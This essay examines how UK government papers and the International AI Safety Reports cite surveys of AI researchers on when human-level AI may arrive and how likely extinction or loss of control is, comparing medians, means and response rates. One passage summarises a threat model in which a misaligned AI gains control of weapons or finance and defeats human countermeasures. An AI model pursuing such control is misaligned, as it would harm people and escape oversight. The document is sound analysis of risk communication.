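# How government and intergovernmental AI risk reports have cited surveys of AI researchers

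## The surveys and the official reports that draw on them

Since 2023, governments and intergovernmental bodies have published a series of reports on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and these reports have to describe what experts think. Experts disagree widely about the most severe risk, that AI might kill or permanently disempower humanity, and there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Official reports can present this disagreement in more than one way, but they have to present it, because leaving the subject out would omit something that many researchers take seriously, and adopting a single view would misstate the field.

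An official report can present expert opinion by printing a figure from a survey of AI researchers, or by using a phrase such as "many experts" or "some researchers" without a figure. Officials can also consult experts themselves through questionnaires, interviews or workshops.

The best-known figures come from the Expert Surveys on Progress in AI, which the Berkeley research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Other surveys of researchers include the NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022 and a University College London survey of more than 4,000 people, but AI Impacts has asked nearly the same questions in every round, so writers can report how the answers have changed as well as what they were. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with 2016.

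Many of the researchers surveyed were themselves uncertain whether advanced AI would turn out well or badly. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good long-run outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. A summary such as "some experts worry, others do not" omits this uncertainty within individual respondents.

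### How an AI Impacts survey works

AI Impacts invites published authors rather than a selected panel of authorities. For the 2023 survey, the team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them. Messages to 1,607 addresses failed, which left 18,459, and 2,778 people answered. The published response rate of 15% counts only the working addresses; with all 20,066 included, it would be just under 14%. The 2022 survey was much smaller because the team wrote only to NeurIPS and ICML authors, and only to a random half of those, having split the address list with another survey.

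The 2023 invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. The team offered $50 or an equivalent reward, after a pilot in which people offered the reward responded at a substantially higher rate than those who were not.

Very few questions go to every respondent. The survey software randomly assigns each person to one of many paths through the questionnaire, and most questions reach between 5% and 50% of the sample. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method explains that this lets the team ask more questions and test whether small changes in wording affect the answers. Because assignment is random, the people who see a given question are an unbiased sample of all respondents. A low response count therefore does not mean that people declined to answer. In 2023, only 655 people, roughly a quarter of the sample, answered a question about extinction within a hundred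 years, because the others had received a different version. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

The surveys produce two kinds of figure that official authors have reason to cite, and AI Impacts computes them differently.

The first is the arrival date of human-level machine intelligence. (The questionnaire has "high-level machine intelligence"; both names go with the abbreviation HLMI.) Respondents read that this exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." They are to think of feasibility and not of adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Half of them name the years by which they would give it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half receive fixed intervals of 10, 20 and 40 years and supply the probabilities. Either way each person contributes three points, each pairing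 a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through each person's three points. Call the curve of respondent *i* F*i*(t), the probability which that person gives to arrival by year t. The team then averages the curves of all n respondents:

F(t) = [F1(t) + F2(t) + … + Fn(t)] / n

The published 50% date is the year in which the combined curve, F(t), reaches 0.5. It can differ from the 50% date of the median respondent, the person in the middle when answers are ranked. Grace and colleagues sometimes call the published date the "median year", meaning the halfway point of the combined curve. Restating "50% by 2047" as "half of researchers expect it by 2047" in an official report changes the claim.

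The averaging also combines two groups that answered differently. In 2023, respondents who gave years put the 50% chance 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The combined figure was 24 years, or 2047. A separate group was asked about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their 50% date was 2116. Grace and colleagues call this 69-year gap surprising because the two events seem nearly the same, and say they do not know what explains it.

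The arithmetic is simpler for the extinction questions. Each respondent enters a percentage, and the median is the middle one when the team ranks them. Everyone receives a question about the long-run impact of human-level machine intelligence. Respondents assume that it will exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since 2022, respondents have also received one of a set of more direct questions, in which they give the probability of something causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differ in the cause they specify and in whether there is a time limit.

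### What the first three surveys found

Only the impact question was asked in all three of the earlier rounds, so the table uses it to compare results over time. The table gives the median and mean probability that respondents assigned to the outcome "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Survey | Invited | Answered | Response rate | 50% arrival date | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
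| 2016 | – | 259 (arrival question only) | somewhat above the 2023 rate | 2061 | 5% | – |
| 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | 20,066 (18,459 reachable) | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% | 9% |

The figures come from Grace and colleagues, except the comparison of response rates for 2016, which comes from AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The number of invitations for 2022 is an estimate, calculated by dividing the 738 responses by the 17% response rate. For 2016, Grace and colleagues' comparison covers the date and the median but not the mean or how participants were recruited.

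The forecast arrival date in the table hardly moved from 2016 to 2022, then came forward by thirteen years in fourteen months. Over the same fourteen months, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome did not change and the mean fell by a third. Respondents came to expect the technology much sooner without becoming more pessimistic about where it leads, at least on this question. An official report that cites the dates and omits the extinction figures gives readers the part of the survey that changed most, but not how bad researchers think the result could be.

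The direct questions give a different picture again. These are the 2023 results for all four wordings:

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answered | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming human-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| "Future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
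| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same | 661 | 10% | – | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" causing the same "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | – | 41% |

Grace and colleagues chart the means for the direct questions without printing the numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the 16.2% as a baseline for its own survey, which put the general question to an audience at Harvard.

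The third row, which asks about loss of control (a situation in which humans can no longer direct or stop AI systems), has the highest median. Extinction through loss of control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so a consistent person cannot consider it more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted himself, but the pattern suggests that naming a mechanism made the outcome seem more likely. AI Impacts infers more cautiously from the four rows together that if people put at least 5% on the narrower versions, the group's view of the general risk must also be at least 5%. Both 5% and 10% are correct medians from the same survey, so readers of an official report need the question's wording to know which one it cites.

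None of the four wordings covers only literal extinction. AI Impacts deliberately broadened the direct questions to include outcomes that would effectively end humanity while leaving people alive, and concedes that nobody can tell from the answers how much probability respondents placed on literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other catastrophes in their written comments. The phrase "a 5% risk of extinction" is therefore narrower than the questions researchers answered.

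Grace and colleagues describe the shares in the last column inconsistently, which matters because people who write official reports copy sentences from papers. In the abstract, the shares are of respondents who gave "at least" a 10% chance, but in the section on extinction they are of those who gave "greater than" 10%. Only "at least" can be right, because if 51% had answered the loss-of-control question with more than 10%, the median would be above 10%, and it is exactly 10%. Since so many respondents chose round numbers, the two phrases could give very different shares.

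### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts collected answers for a fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote on 30 July 2025 that the results "should be out soon", in reply to AlexChalk's forum question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). The figures that follow come from a Hungarian news site's report on the survey, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), not from AI Impacts' own paper, so anyone citing them officially should check them against the paper first. Portfolio gives the 2022 forecast as 2059, for instance, while Grace and colleagues give 2060.

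According to Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The 50% arrival date moved earlier again, from 2047 to 2042. The date for automating every occupation was 2098, so the unexplained gap between the answers to the two questions shrank to 56 years.

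The median answer to the general extinction question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three direct versions combined, 1,489 respondents gave a mean of 18.2%; 51% of them gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. AI Impacts cautions that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where the team collects addresses.

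The median answer to the general question doubled in fourteen months, from 5% to 10%, but the other statistics suggest only a small change in opinion. The mean rose by about two points, from 16.2% to 18.3%. The share of respondents giving at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. The 2023 figure pools the versions in the table above, weighted by their number of respondents. Because 5% and 10% are both popular answers, a shift of four or five respondents in a hundred was enough to move the median from one to the other.

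### Median, mean and threshold share

An official author with room for one sentence will usually print one statistic, and the choice matters more than it may seem. Suppose that nine researchers answer an extinction question as follows (the answers are invented):

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, **5%**, 10%, 15%, 30%, 80%

The median is the fifth answer, 5%. The mean is the sum, 144, divided by nine, which is 16%. Four of the nine, or 44%, gave at least 10%. This last figure is a threshold share, the proportion of respondents at or above a chosen level. All three figures describe the same nine people. The real answers to the general question in 2023 were similar, with a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2% and 47% at or above 10%.

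If the most worried researcher changes her answer from 80% to 20%, the mean drops from 16% to about 9%, while the median and the threshold share stay the same. If the person who answered 10% answers 9% instead, the threshold share falls from four in nine to three in nine, the mean falls by a ninth of a percentage point, and the median doesn't change. The median shifts only if somebody crosses the middle of the ranking or the middle person changes her answer. If she goes from 5% to 8%, the median also rises to 8%, and the mean rises by a third of a percentage point.

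The mean is sensitive to a few very high answers. Whether that is a fault depends on the author's purpose. An author who treats the survey as a single pooled forecast may want the 80% to count, since a minority with strong reasons could be right. The median better describes what a typical researcher believes, but it doesn't show how high the answers above it are. With a median of 5%, the four higher answers could all be 6% or all be 90%.

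A threshold share gives some information about spread and is easy to put into words, but the author has to pick the threshold. In the invented data, five in nine gave at least 5%, and a different but overlapping five in nine gave less than 10%. "Most researchers see at least a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe" and "most researchers put the chance of catastrophe below one in ten" are therefore both true, though few readers would guess that they summarise the same set of answers. The real impact question in 2023 also supports both summaries, since 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5% and 62% gave it less than 10%.

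Press coverage of the 2023 results reported only the median. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which suggested that the survey may have an alarmist bias (AI Impacts disputes this), describes the headlines of early January 2024 as variations on a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. AI Impacts' own summary said that median respondents gave 5% or more and that between a third and a half of participants gave 10% or more. These two statistics fit in one sentence and show both the median and that a large minority gave much higher estimates. Citing both is probably the best compromise for an official report with little space.

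### The official documents and their standing

The 2022 survey was the newest that the UK government could cite in the papers it published in October 2023, because AI Impacts was still collecting answers to the 2023 survey. The 2023 results became public in January 2024. The 2024 results came out too late for any of the documents below to cite.

The documents also differ in how far they commit anyone to a position. None of them states government policy, though readers have sometimes assumed otherwise because of the official covers.

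- October 2023: *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- October 2023: *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, from the UK Government Office for Science. An evidence paper that accompanied the discussion paper.
- March 2024: *Defense in Depth*, by the company Gladstone AI. A commissioned study, which the US Department of State paid for without adopting its views.
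- May 2024: the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. An independent synthesis of research by a group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.
- September 2024: *Governing AI for Humanity*, from the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI. Recommendations from an advisory body, which do not bind member states.
- January 2025: the first full *International AI Safety Report*, an independent synthesis, again under Bengio.
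- February 2026: the second *International AI Safety Report*, with the same standing.

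## The UK papers of 2023: arrival dates cited, extinction estimates left out

The UK government published *Frontier AI* online on 25 October 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote the main paper, and the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote Annex A. GO-Science also wrote a longer set of scenarios, which was added to the web page in April 2025 as Annex C. Both bodies used surveys of AI researchers to say when human-level AI might arrive. Several of those surveys also asked how likely an extremely bad outcome was, but neither body included the answers.

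### The 10% date

The main text of the UK government's *Frontier AI* cites arrival dates in a passage on AI agents that could do most economically valuable tasks better than human experts. It says several leading companies are trying to build such agents and believe they may succeed this decade. It then cites "some surveys" of published machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gives human-level machine intelligence a chance of more than 10% by 2035, "though these surveys have been critiqued". The next sentence adds that forecasts based on computing costs and the growth of research sometimes also put the chance above 10% by 2035. DSIT did not explain why it chose 10% or 2035. It may have wanted one measure for both methods, since the figures match.

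Footnote 100 cites three surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 AI Impacts survey, and DSIT cited the 2018 journal version. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a late-2019 survey outside the AI Impacts series, although two of its authors had worked on the 2016 survey. The third is the 2022 AI Impacts survey.

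The 2016 answers comfortably support DSIT's claim of "more than 10%". Grace and colleagues found that the combined forecast gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance within 9 years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061). A straight line between those two points passes through about 21% in 2035. The real curve bends, so this estimate is rough, but it shows that 10% is a low floor and that DSIT could have written "roughly one in five" on the same evidence.

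The words "median respondent" need qualifying because the 2016 dates come from the averaged curve, which need not match the median respondent's forecast. If five researchers put the chance of arrival by 2035 at 0%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, their average is about 17% but their median is 5%, so "more than 10%" would be false of the median respondent. The median respondent in the real surveys may well have given a chance above 10%, but the averaged curve doesn't establish that.

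Zhang and colleagues used a different method to combine their respondents' answers. They fitted a gamma curve, which is defined by its shape and scale, to each person's forecast, then took the median shape and the median scale separately. The resulting curve is closer to a typical respondent's view, although it need not match any real person's. It is steeper than the averaged curve but reaches 50% in almost the same year, so it reaches 10% later. The 10% date therefore depends more on the choice of method than the 50% date does, and DSIT printed only the 10% figure.

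The surveys also covered somewhat different events from the one DSIT described. The 2016 AI Impacts definition covered every task, which is stricter than DSIT's condition of doing "most" valuable tasks better than experts. Grace and colleagues point out that less demanding definitions should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. The 2016 answers therefore probably understate the chance of DSIT's agents arriving by 2035. The 2019 definition is harder to compare with DSIT's because it covers more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which is more than "most", but requires machines only to beat the median person paid to do each task. DSIT did not mention these differences.

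### The respondent counts in footnote 100

DSIT gave sample sizes and response rates for the three surveys, and they differ from the published ones as follows.

| Survey | Count in footnote 100 | Count in the publication | Rate in footnote 100 | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Grace and colleagues | 406 | 352 of 1,634 invited | 20% | 21% |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | 296 | 524 of 2,652 invited, of whom 296 remained for the forecasts | 20% | 20% |
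| 2022, AI Impacts | 734 | 738 | 17% | 17% |

DSIT probably took its figure of 406 from a comparison in the paper by Grace and colleagues, who gathered public information on 406 respondents and 399 non-respondents to check whether the people who answered were unusual. They do not say why this comparison includes more respondents than the 352 they report for the whole survey. The figure of 406 also does not match the 20% given beside it, since 406 out of 1,634 is 25%. Both 406 and 352 are too high for a sentence about arrival dates, because only 259 people answered the arrival question in 2016.

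The 2019 entry combines a count and a response rate from different groups. Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 people, and 524 replied, a response rate of 20%. Of those 524, 214 skipped the forecasting questions, 12 gave cumulative probabilities that did not rise steadily over time, as they must, and 2 typed unintelligible text instead of a number. The remaining 296 were only 11% of those invited. Anyone who reads "296" and "20%" together will conclude that the team invited about 1,500 people.

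DSIT said critics had faulted the 2022 survey for its low response rate. That rate, 17%, was only three or four points below those of the other two surveys, and the 11% whose forecasts Zhang and colleagues could use is lower than any rate in the footnote. Response rates therefore don't make the two older surveys clearly sounder. The difference between 734 and 738 for 2022 is too small to matter, and DSIT gave no source for its number.

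Footnote 100 is more reliable on bias. DSIT wrote that the checks made in both older surveys found no significant sign of response bias but could not exclude bias in things they had not measured. This matches the conclusion of Grace and colleagues, whose comparison found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. Zhang and colleagues did find that their respondents had been cited less and worked more often at universities than the people who did not reply, but they judged the level of bias unconcerning.

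### The 50% dates in Annex A

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI*, written by GO-Science, cites survey estimates of when human-level AI will arrive but not of extinction risk. Paragraph 33 reports that in surveys from 2011 to 2022, the date by which human-level AI had a 50% likelihood ranged from 2040 to 2068, with large differences between respondents.

| | Main paper (DSIT) | Annex A (GO-Science) |
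|---|---|---|
| Statistic | More than 10% by 2035 | 50% by 2040 to 2068 |
| Distance from October 2023 | 12 years | 17 to 45 years |
| Surveys behind it | Three, named in footnote 100 | None named in paragraph 33; six works listed at paragraph 21 |
| Caveat | "these surveys have been critiqued" | Different questions and definitions, small samples, poor design, possible selection bias |

The list at paragraph 21 begins with a 1973 paper and includes the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022, so GO-Science and DSIT drew partly on the same answers. It also includes *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports the results of a short questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The list repeats a 2019 survey by Gruetzemacher and omits the one by Zhang and colleagues. GO-Science did not say which surveys mark the ends of its range, but the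 range is credible. Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys on the subject since 1972 and found that, from 2016 on, most of the combined forecasts fell between 2040 and 2070.

The main paper and the annex are consistent, because a forecast can pass 10% before 2035 and reach 50% in the 2060s, as the 2016 one did. In the same 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked a separate group about the full automation of labour, and got a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122. An official could therefore accurately cite 2025, 2036, 2061 or 2138 from that survey.

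Someone who reads only the main paper will probably think the next few governments may have to deal with human-level AI, while someone who reads only paragraph 33 is more likely to leave it to the middle of the century. The early date matters for preparation despite its modest probability, since governments prepare for floods and pandemics that are far less likely than one in ten in a given decade. But few readers will notice that "more than 10% by 2035" is also compatible with a nearly 90% chance that human-level AI won't exist by then. The 50% date is better for describing what researchers expect. Printing the two dates together, as Grace and colleagues did, would have added only half a sentence and prevented both misreadings.

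The range from 2040 to 2068 also makes researchers look more united than they were, because its 28-year spread only compares the results of whole surveys. Within the 2016 survey alone, respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a 50% date of 2046, while those who took theirs in North America gave 2090, a gap of 44 years. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference between regions in 2019. They also found that people who named years gave forecasts 57% shorter than people who supplied probabilities. When they went back to participants from 2016, the 49 whose answers they could match had moved their combined 50% date from 2062 to 2076, although a group that small could shift that far by chance. GO-Science mentions large differences between respondents but gives none of these figures.

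GO-Science also consulted experts itself, and more than 50 contributed to the UK government's Annex A between April and September 2023. Their dates for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at human level or above on most cognitive tasks, ranged "from 2025 to 2070 to never" (paragraph 33). Several people at the leading laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years, while others did not consider it possible at all. According to a note, this was not a large survey, and GO-Science does not claim that the sample was representative.

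The answer "never" in the informal consultation is informative because the combined survey forecasts cannot show it. They use a gamma curve, which always rises to 100% eventually. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may think human-level machine intelligence will never arrive, and for that reason they advise caution with the far end of their curve.

GO-Science also discussed who was making the predictions more than DSIT did. It noted that many of the experts who say AGI is imminent have a commercial interest in it, and that companies need to keep investors' attention. That caution applies more to the laboratory staff it interviewed than to the survey respondents, who mostly worked at universities. According to Grace and colleagues, 82% of respondents in 2016 worked at universities and 21% in industry, so some evidently worked in both.

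### The NLP Community Metasurvey and footnote 102

After giving the 10% date, DSIT wrote in the UK government's main paper that many, "if not most", other researchers do not expect AI that generally matches human performance within twenty years and "do not agree that it is a concern". It is not clear whom "other" excludes. Footnote 102 cites two sources for the sentence, the NLP Community Metasurvey and a 2022 article by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims that AGI is near.

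Julian Michael and colleagues ran the Metasurvey in May and June 2022 among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They asked participants whether they agreed with a series of contested statements. They also asked them to guess how the rest of the field would answer, which explains the "meta" in the name. About 480 people took part. About two thirds of them were in the primary target group, researchers with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues.

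The Metasurvey has no question about arrival dates, so it cannot support the first half of DSIT's sentence. The surveys in footnote 100, which DSIT attached to a different sentence, are good evidence for it. Their combined forecasts do not reach 50% until about 2060, and twenty years from the main paper's publication is 2043. It is reasonable to infer that many researchers, and probably most, thought arrival by 2043 less likely than not.

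The Metasurvey results on concern point the other way. Nearly six in ten respondents agreed that NLP researchers should make it a significant priority to understand how AGI might develop and what benefits and risks it would bring. A similar share agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. About four in ten did not call understanding AGI a priority, which supports "many do not agree that it is a concern" but not "most".

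One result in the Metasurvey fits "most" better. Only a little over a third of respondents agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. If "a concern" means a disaster on that scale, most respondents did not share it. But "it" in DSIT's sentence refers to AI that matches human performance, so the question about AGI is the closer match. A reader told only that most researchers are unconcerned would also not expect that more than a third of respondents thought such a disaster plausible.

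Footnote 100 contains further evidence against the second half of the sentence. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers whether society should give research on minimising the risks of AI a higher priority than it had at the time. 48% said yes, and 12% wanted a lower priority. The question was about AI risk in general, and a person may want more research into a danger without being much worried by it. Still, among those who wanted a change, four times as many favoured a higher priority as a lower one, which is hard to reconcile with most people in the field seeing nothing to be concerned about.

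Marcus's article represents the sceptical position, but it doesn't show how many others agree with him. GO-Science cited the same article in Annex A for a more modest claim, that AI researchers disagree widely about whether and when AGI will arrive. The sentence in the main paper would have been accurate if DSIT had split it into two claims, that most researchers probably do not expect human-level AI within twenty years and that a large minority do not think it should be a priority.

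### What the papers offer on catastrophe

In the UK government's main paper, DSIT discussed the gravest risk under the heading of loss of control. It wrote that many experts think the likelihood is "very low", and that some believe focusing on this risk distracts from present harms. It also wrote that many other experts see losing control of advanced AI as "a real possibility" that could be permanent and catastrophic. Footnotes 248 and 249 give the evidence for these views, and neither cites a survey.

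Footnote 248 cites only *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an opinion article by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. The article is good evidence that some people, including Bender and Hanna, consider the subject a distraction, but it is no evidence for the statement that many experts put the likelihood very low.

In footnote 249, DSIT also named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winners who have both spoken of catastrophic harm from loss of control. It then quoted the 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DSIT said the signatories included the chief executives of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and more than 100 professors of AI.

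The statement shows that more than a handful of prominent people are concerned, which is enough to support "many experts are concerned". It doesn't show what share of the field agrees, because people chose whether to sign and nobody counted those who read it and declined. It also doesn't show how likely the signatories thought extinction was. The statement is about priority, so somebody who puts the risk at 1% could sign it sincerely, and would also count among those who think the likelihood very low. DSIT's two groups of "many experts" may therefore overlap, though the "however" between them suggests they are separate.

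The main paper also varies in how it describes the size of each group. In the summary that opens the section on loss of control, "some experts" are concerned, but a few lines later "many" are. The doubters are "many" in that section, but in the introduction "some experts" believe some of the risks are overstated, and in the conclusion "some" think loss of control is very unlikely. These phrases can all be true, since many people can still be only some of the field, but a journalist or official who quotes the summary will report a different balance from one who quotes the body.

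In paragraphs 86 to 88 of the UK government's Annex A, GO-Science described a "loud and contentious debate" over whether AI poses an existential risk, which it defined as human extinction or societal collapse. It wrote that there was not enough evidence to rule out that future frontier systems could pose such a threat if they were misaligned or inadequately controlled, but that many experts consider this very unlikely and see few plausible ways for it to happen. A model would need some control over systems such as weapons or finance, and would then have to use them while defeating every countermeasure.

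The sentence about "many experts" in paragraph 87 has no reference. It may summarise what GO-Science heard in its consultation, but the annex has no tally of the answers, and the list of people thanked ranges from Hinton and the head of DeepMind to academics with very different views. The executive summary replaces "very low likelihood" with "highly unlikely". This matters because the annex reproduces the government's probability scale, which assigns percentages to such phrases.

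In the web version of this part of Annex A, the reference numbers in the text are one higher than the matching entries in the reference list. GO-Science cites number 114 for the worry that distant risks draw attention away from immediate ones, but the source that fits is the article by Bender and Hanna, at 113. Number 114 is *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which catalogues the dangers that Bender and Hanna want people to worry about less.

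A text search of the main paper and Annex A found no estimate of the probability of extinction. The word "extinction" appears once in the main paper, in the quotation from the 2023 statement, and once in the annex, in the note defining existential risk. The best-known survey result on extinction appears only in the annex's reference list, in the title of a critical post by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who asks whether half of AI researchers really see a one-in-ten chance of AI killing everyone. GO-Science cited the post as a source on the weaknesses of surveys.

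GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024, Annex C) describes existential risk in almost the same words in its introduction: many experts consider it very unlikely, with few plausible routes to it. It gives no figure either. GO-Science concluded from the disagreement that policymakers face a high degree of uncertainty.

Both offices could have cited figures, since all three surveys in footnote 100 asked about the long-run impact of human-level machine intelligence. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016 and 2022, and 2% in 2019, based on 373 answers. The 2016 result is in the main text of the paper that DSIT cited, and the 2019 result is on the second page of the paper by Zhang and colleagues. An official who feared sounding alarmist could also have quoted the favourable estimates from 2019. The median researcher gave 20% to an extremely good outcome and 27%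 to one that was good on balance, and Zhang and colleagues reasonably described their respondents as optimistic.

Both offices cited survey percentages on other subjects. DSIT reported in the UK government's main paper that 30% of British adults who go online are unsure whether information is true or do not consider the question. GO-Science printed figures together with their weakness in Annex A, which reported that 5% of adults say they use AI a lot and 45% a little, but that nobody knows what the respondents counted as using AI.

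### The case for leaving the estimates out

The best argument for the omission is that DSIT's conclusion does not need a probability. The UK government's main paper was background for a summit, written to set out evidence for risks and argue for more research. DSIT concluded that these risks require further research "regardless of likelihood". If a reader would support that research at either 1% or 10%, the recommendation does not depend on which figure is right. Annex A similarly states that the evidence is insufficient to rule out an existential threat, a modest claim that does not require a forecast.

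In paragraph 20 of the UK government's Annex A, GO-Science also raised general objections to quantitative forecasting, calling it a limited tool that often overestimates or underestimates technological progress and can rest on too narrow a pool of expertise. It listed organisational culture, legislation, regulation and public acceptance among the things a forecast for AI may miss. These matter more for an extinction estimate than for an arrival date, because whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on what governments and companies do about it. As GO-Science observed in paragraph 84, a new risk materialises only if the strategies for managing it fail. A respondent who writes "5%" has made some assumption about those strategies, but readers cannot tell from the figure what it was.

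A related argument, which neither office makes, is that machine-learning researchers know something about how fast their field advances, but publishing at a machine-learning conference does not qualify them in the other subjects that bear on extinction. GO-Science says in paragraph 88 that an existential disaster would also involve control over weapons or financial systems and the failure of human countermeasures. Forecasts of progress can also be checked against events, which nobody will ever do with a forecast of extinction. DSIT cited a scoring of predictions from the 2016 survey when it remarked that progress has greatly exceeded experts' expectations in many areas and fallen short in others.

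GO-Science also used scenarios to deal with extreme outcomes. In Annex C, it combined five uncertainties, such as the capability of AI systems and the degree of global cooperation, each with two extreme settings, which makes 32 combinations. It removed those that seemed incoherent, which left 13, and experts voted on which to develop into the final five. Annex C separately lists an AI that improves itself until it exceeds all human ability as a "wildcard", possible but not likely by 2030. Officials are meant to test their plans against each of these futures, so a scenario has to be plausible but doesn't need a percentage attached. A percentage might even do harm by encouraging officials to prepare only for the most likely scenario.

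These arguments justify caution about extinction figures, but they do not fully explain why the papers cited arrival dates but omitted extinction estimates. The caveats about small samples, poor design and selection bias apply to both, because the same people answered both questions in the same questionnaires. DSIT and GO-Science printed the dates with the caveats attached, and could have done the same for the extinction estimates in one sentence, such as "In three surveys of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, a probability of 2% to 5%, though these surveys have been critiqued."

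Such a sentence would also have made the verbal summaries easier to interpret. "Very low" could mean one in twenty or one in a million, which would justify different policies. Readers have to guess which was meant, using only an opinion article and a list of signatories.

Neither office explains in these papers why it left the estimates out. Officials may have distrusted the surveys, as the citation of Mitchell's post suggests, or they may have expected a percentage to dominate headlines about the summit. They may also not have thought to include the estimates, since they were already citing the surveys for arrival dates elsewhere in the text. All three explanations are inferences, and the documents are consistent with each.

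## The International AI Safety Report: how it describes expert disagreement

The countries that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to support an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio has chaired all three editions: an interim report in 2024 and full reports in 2025 and 2026.

The UK government's 2023 papers included arrival dates from surveys but left out the extinction estimates. The two full International AI Safety Reports omit both from their discussions of future capabilities and of how likely loss of control is, and describe expert opinion on these subjects in words. In 2026 the report began to include some expert forecasts, but on narrower questions such as mathematics scores and electricity use.

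### The writers, the panel and the record of dissent

The reports of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired the International AI Safety Report, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The IPCC uses a fixed likelihood scale, on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Bengio's teams adopted the idea of an international synthesis, but they attach no percentages to the words when they write that some experts consider loss of control "likely" or "implausible".

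The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists 96 contributing experts, including a writing group, senior advisers and an advisory panel with one nominee each from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The writers had full discretion over the content, and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for it. Some nominees were officials (the American worked at the Department of Commerce), so governments could comment on how the writers described expert opinion but could not dictate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) specifies that the panel gave "technical feedback only". Its list of nominating countries does not include the United States, and its abstract counts 29 nations instead of 30.

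Each edition has a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government, although the 2026 wording is the softer "does not necessarily represent". "Some experts" in these reports therefore describes the field as the writers see it, not a count of the contributors. Bengio could have polled the contributors, much as GO-Science consulted experts for Annex A, but the discussions of loss of control include no such poll. Unfamiliarity with surveys is unlikely to be the reason, because Julian Michael, who ran the NLP Community Metasurvey, was in the 2025 writing group.

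The editions also differ in where they put dissent. In his foreword to the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that the team had tried to address disagreement "with intellectual honesty", and that "dissecting these differences" would help policymakers. That edition's contents page lists a "Differing views" section starting on page 86, followed by the glossary on page 87. Neither full report lists such a section in its contents.

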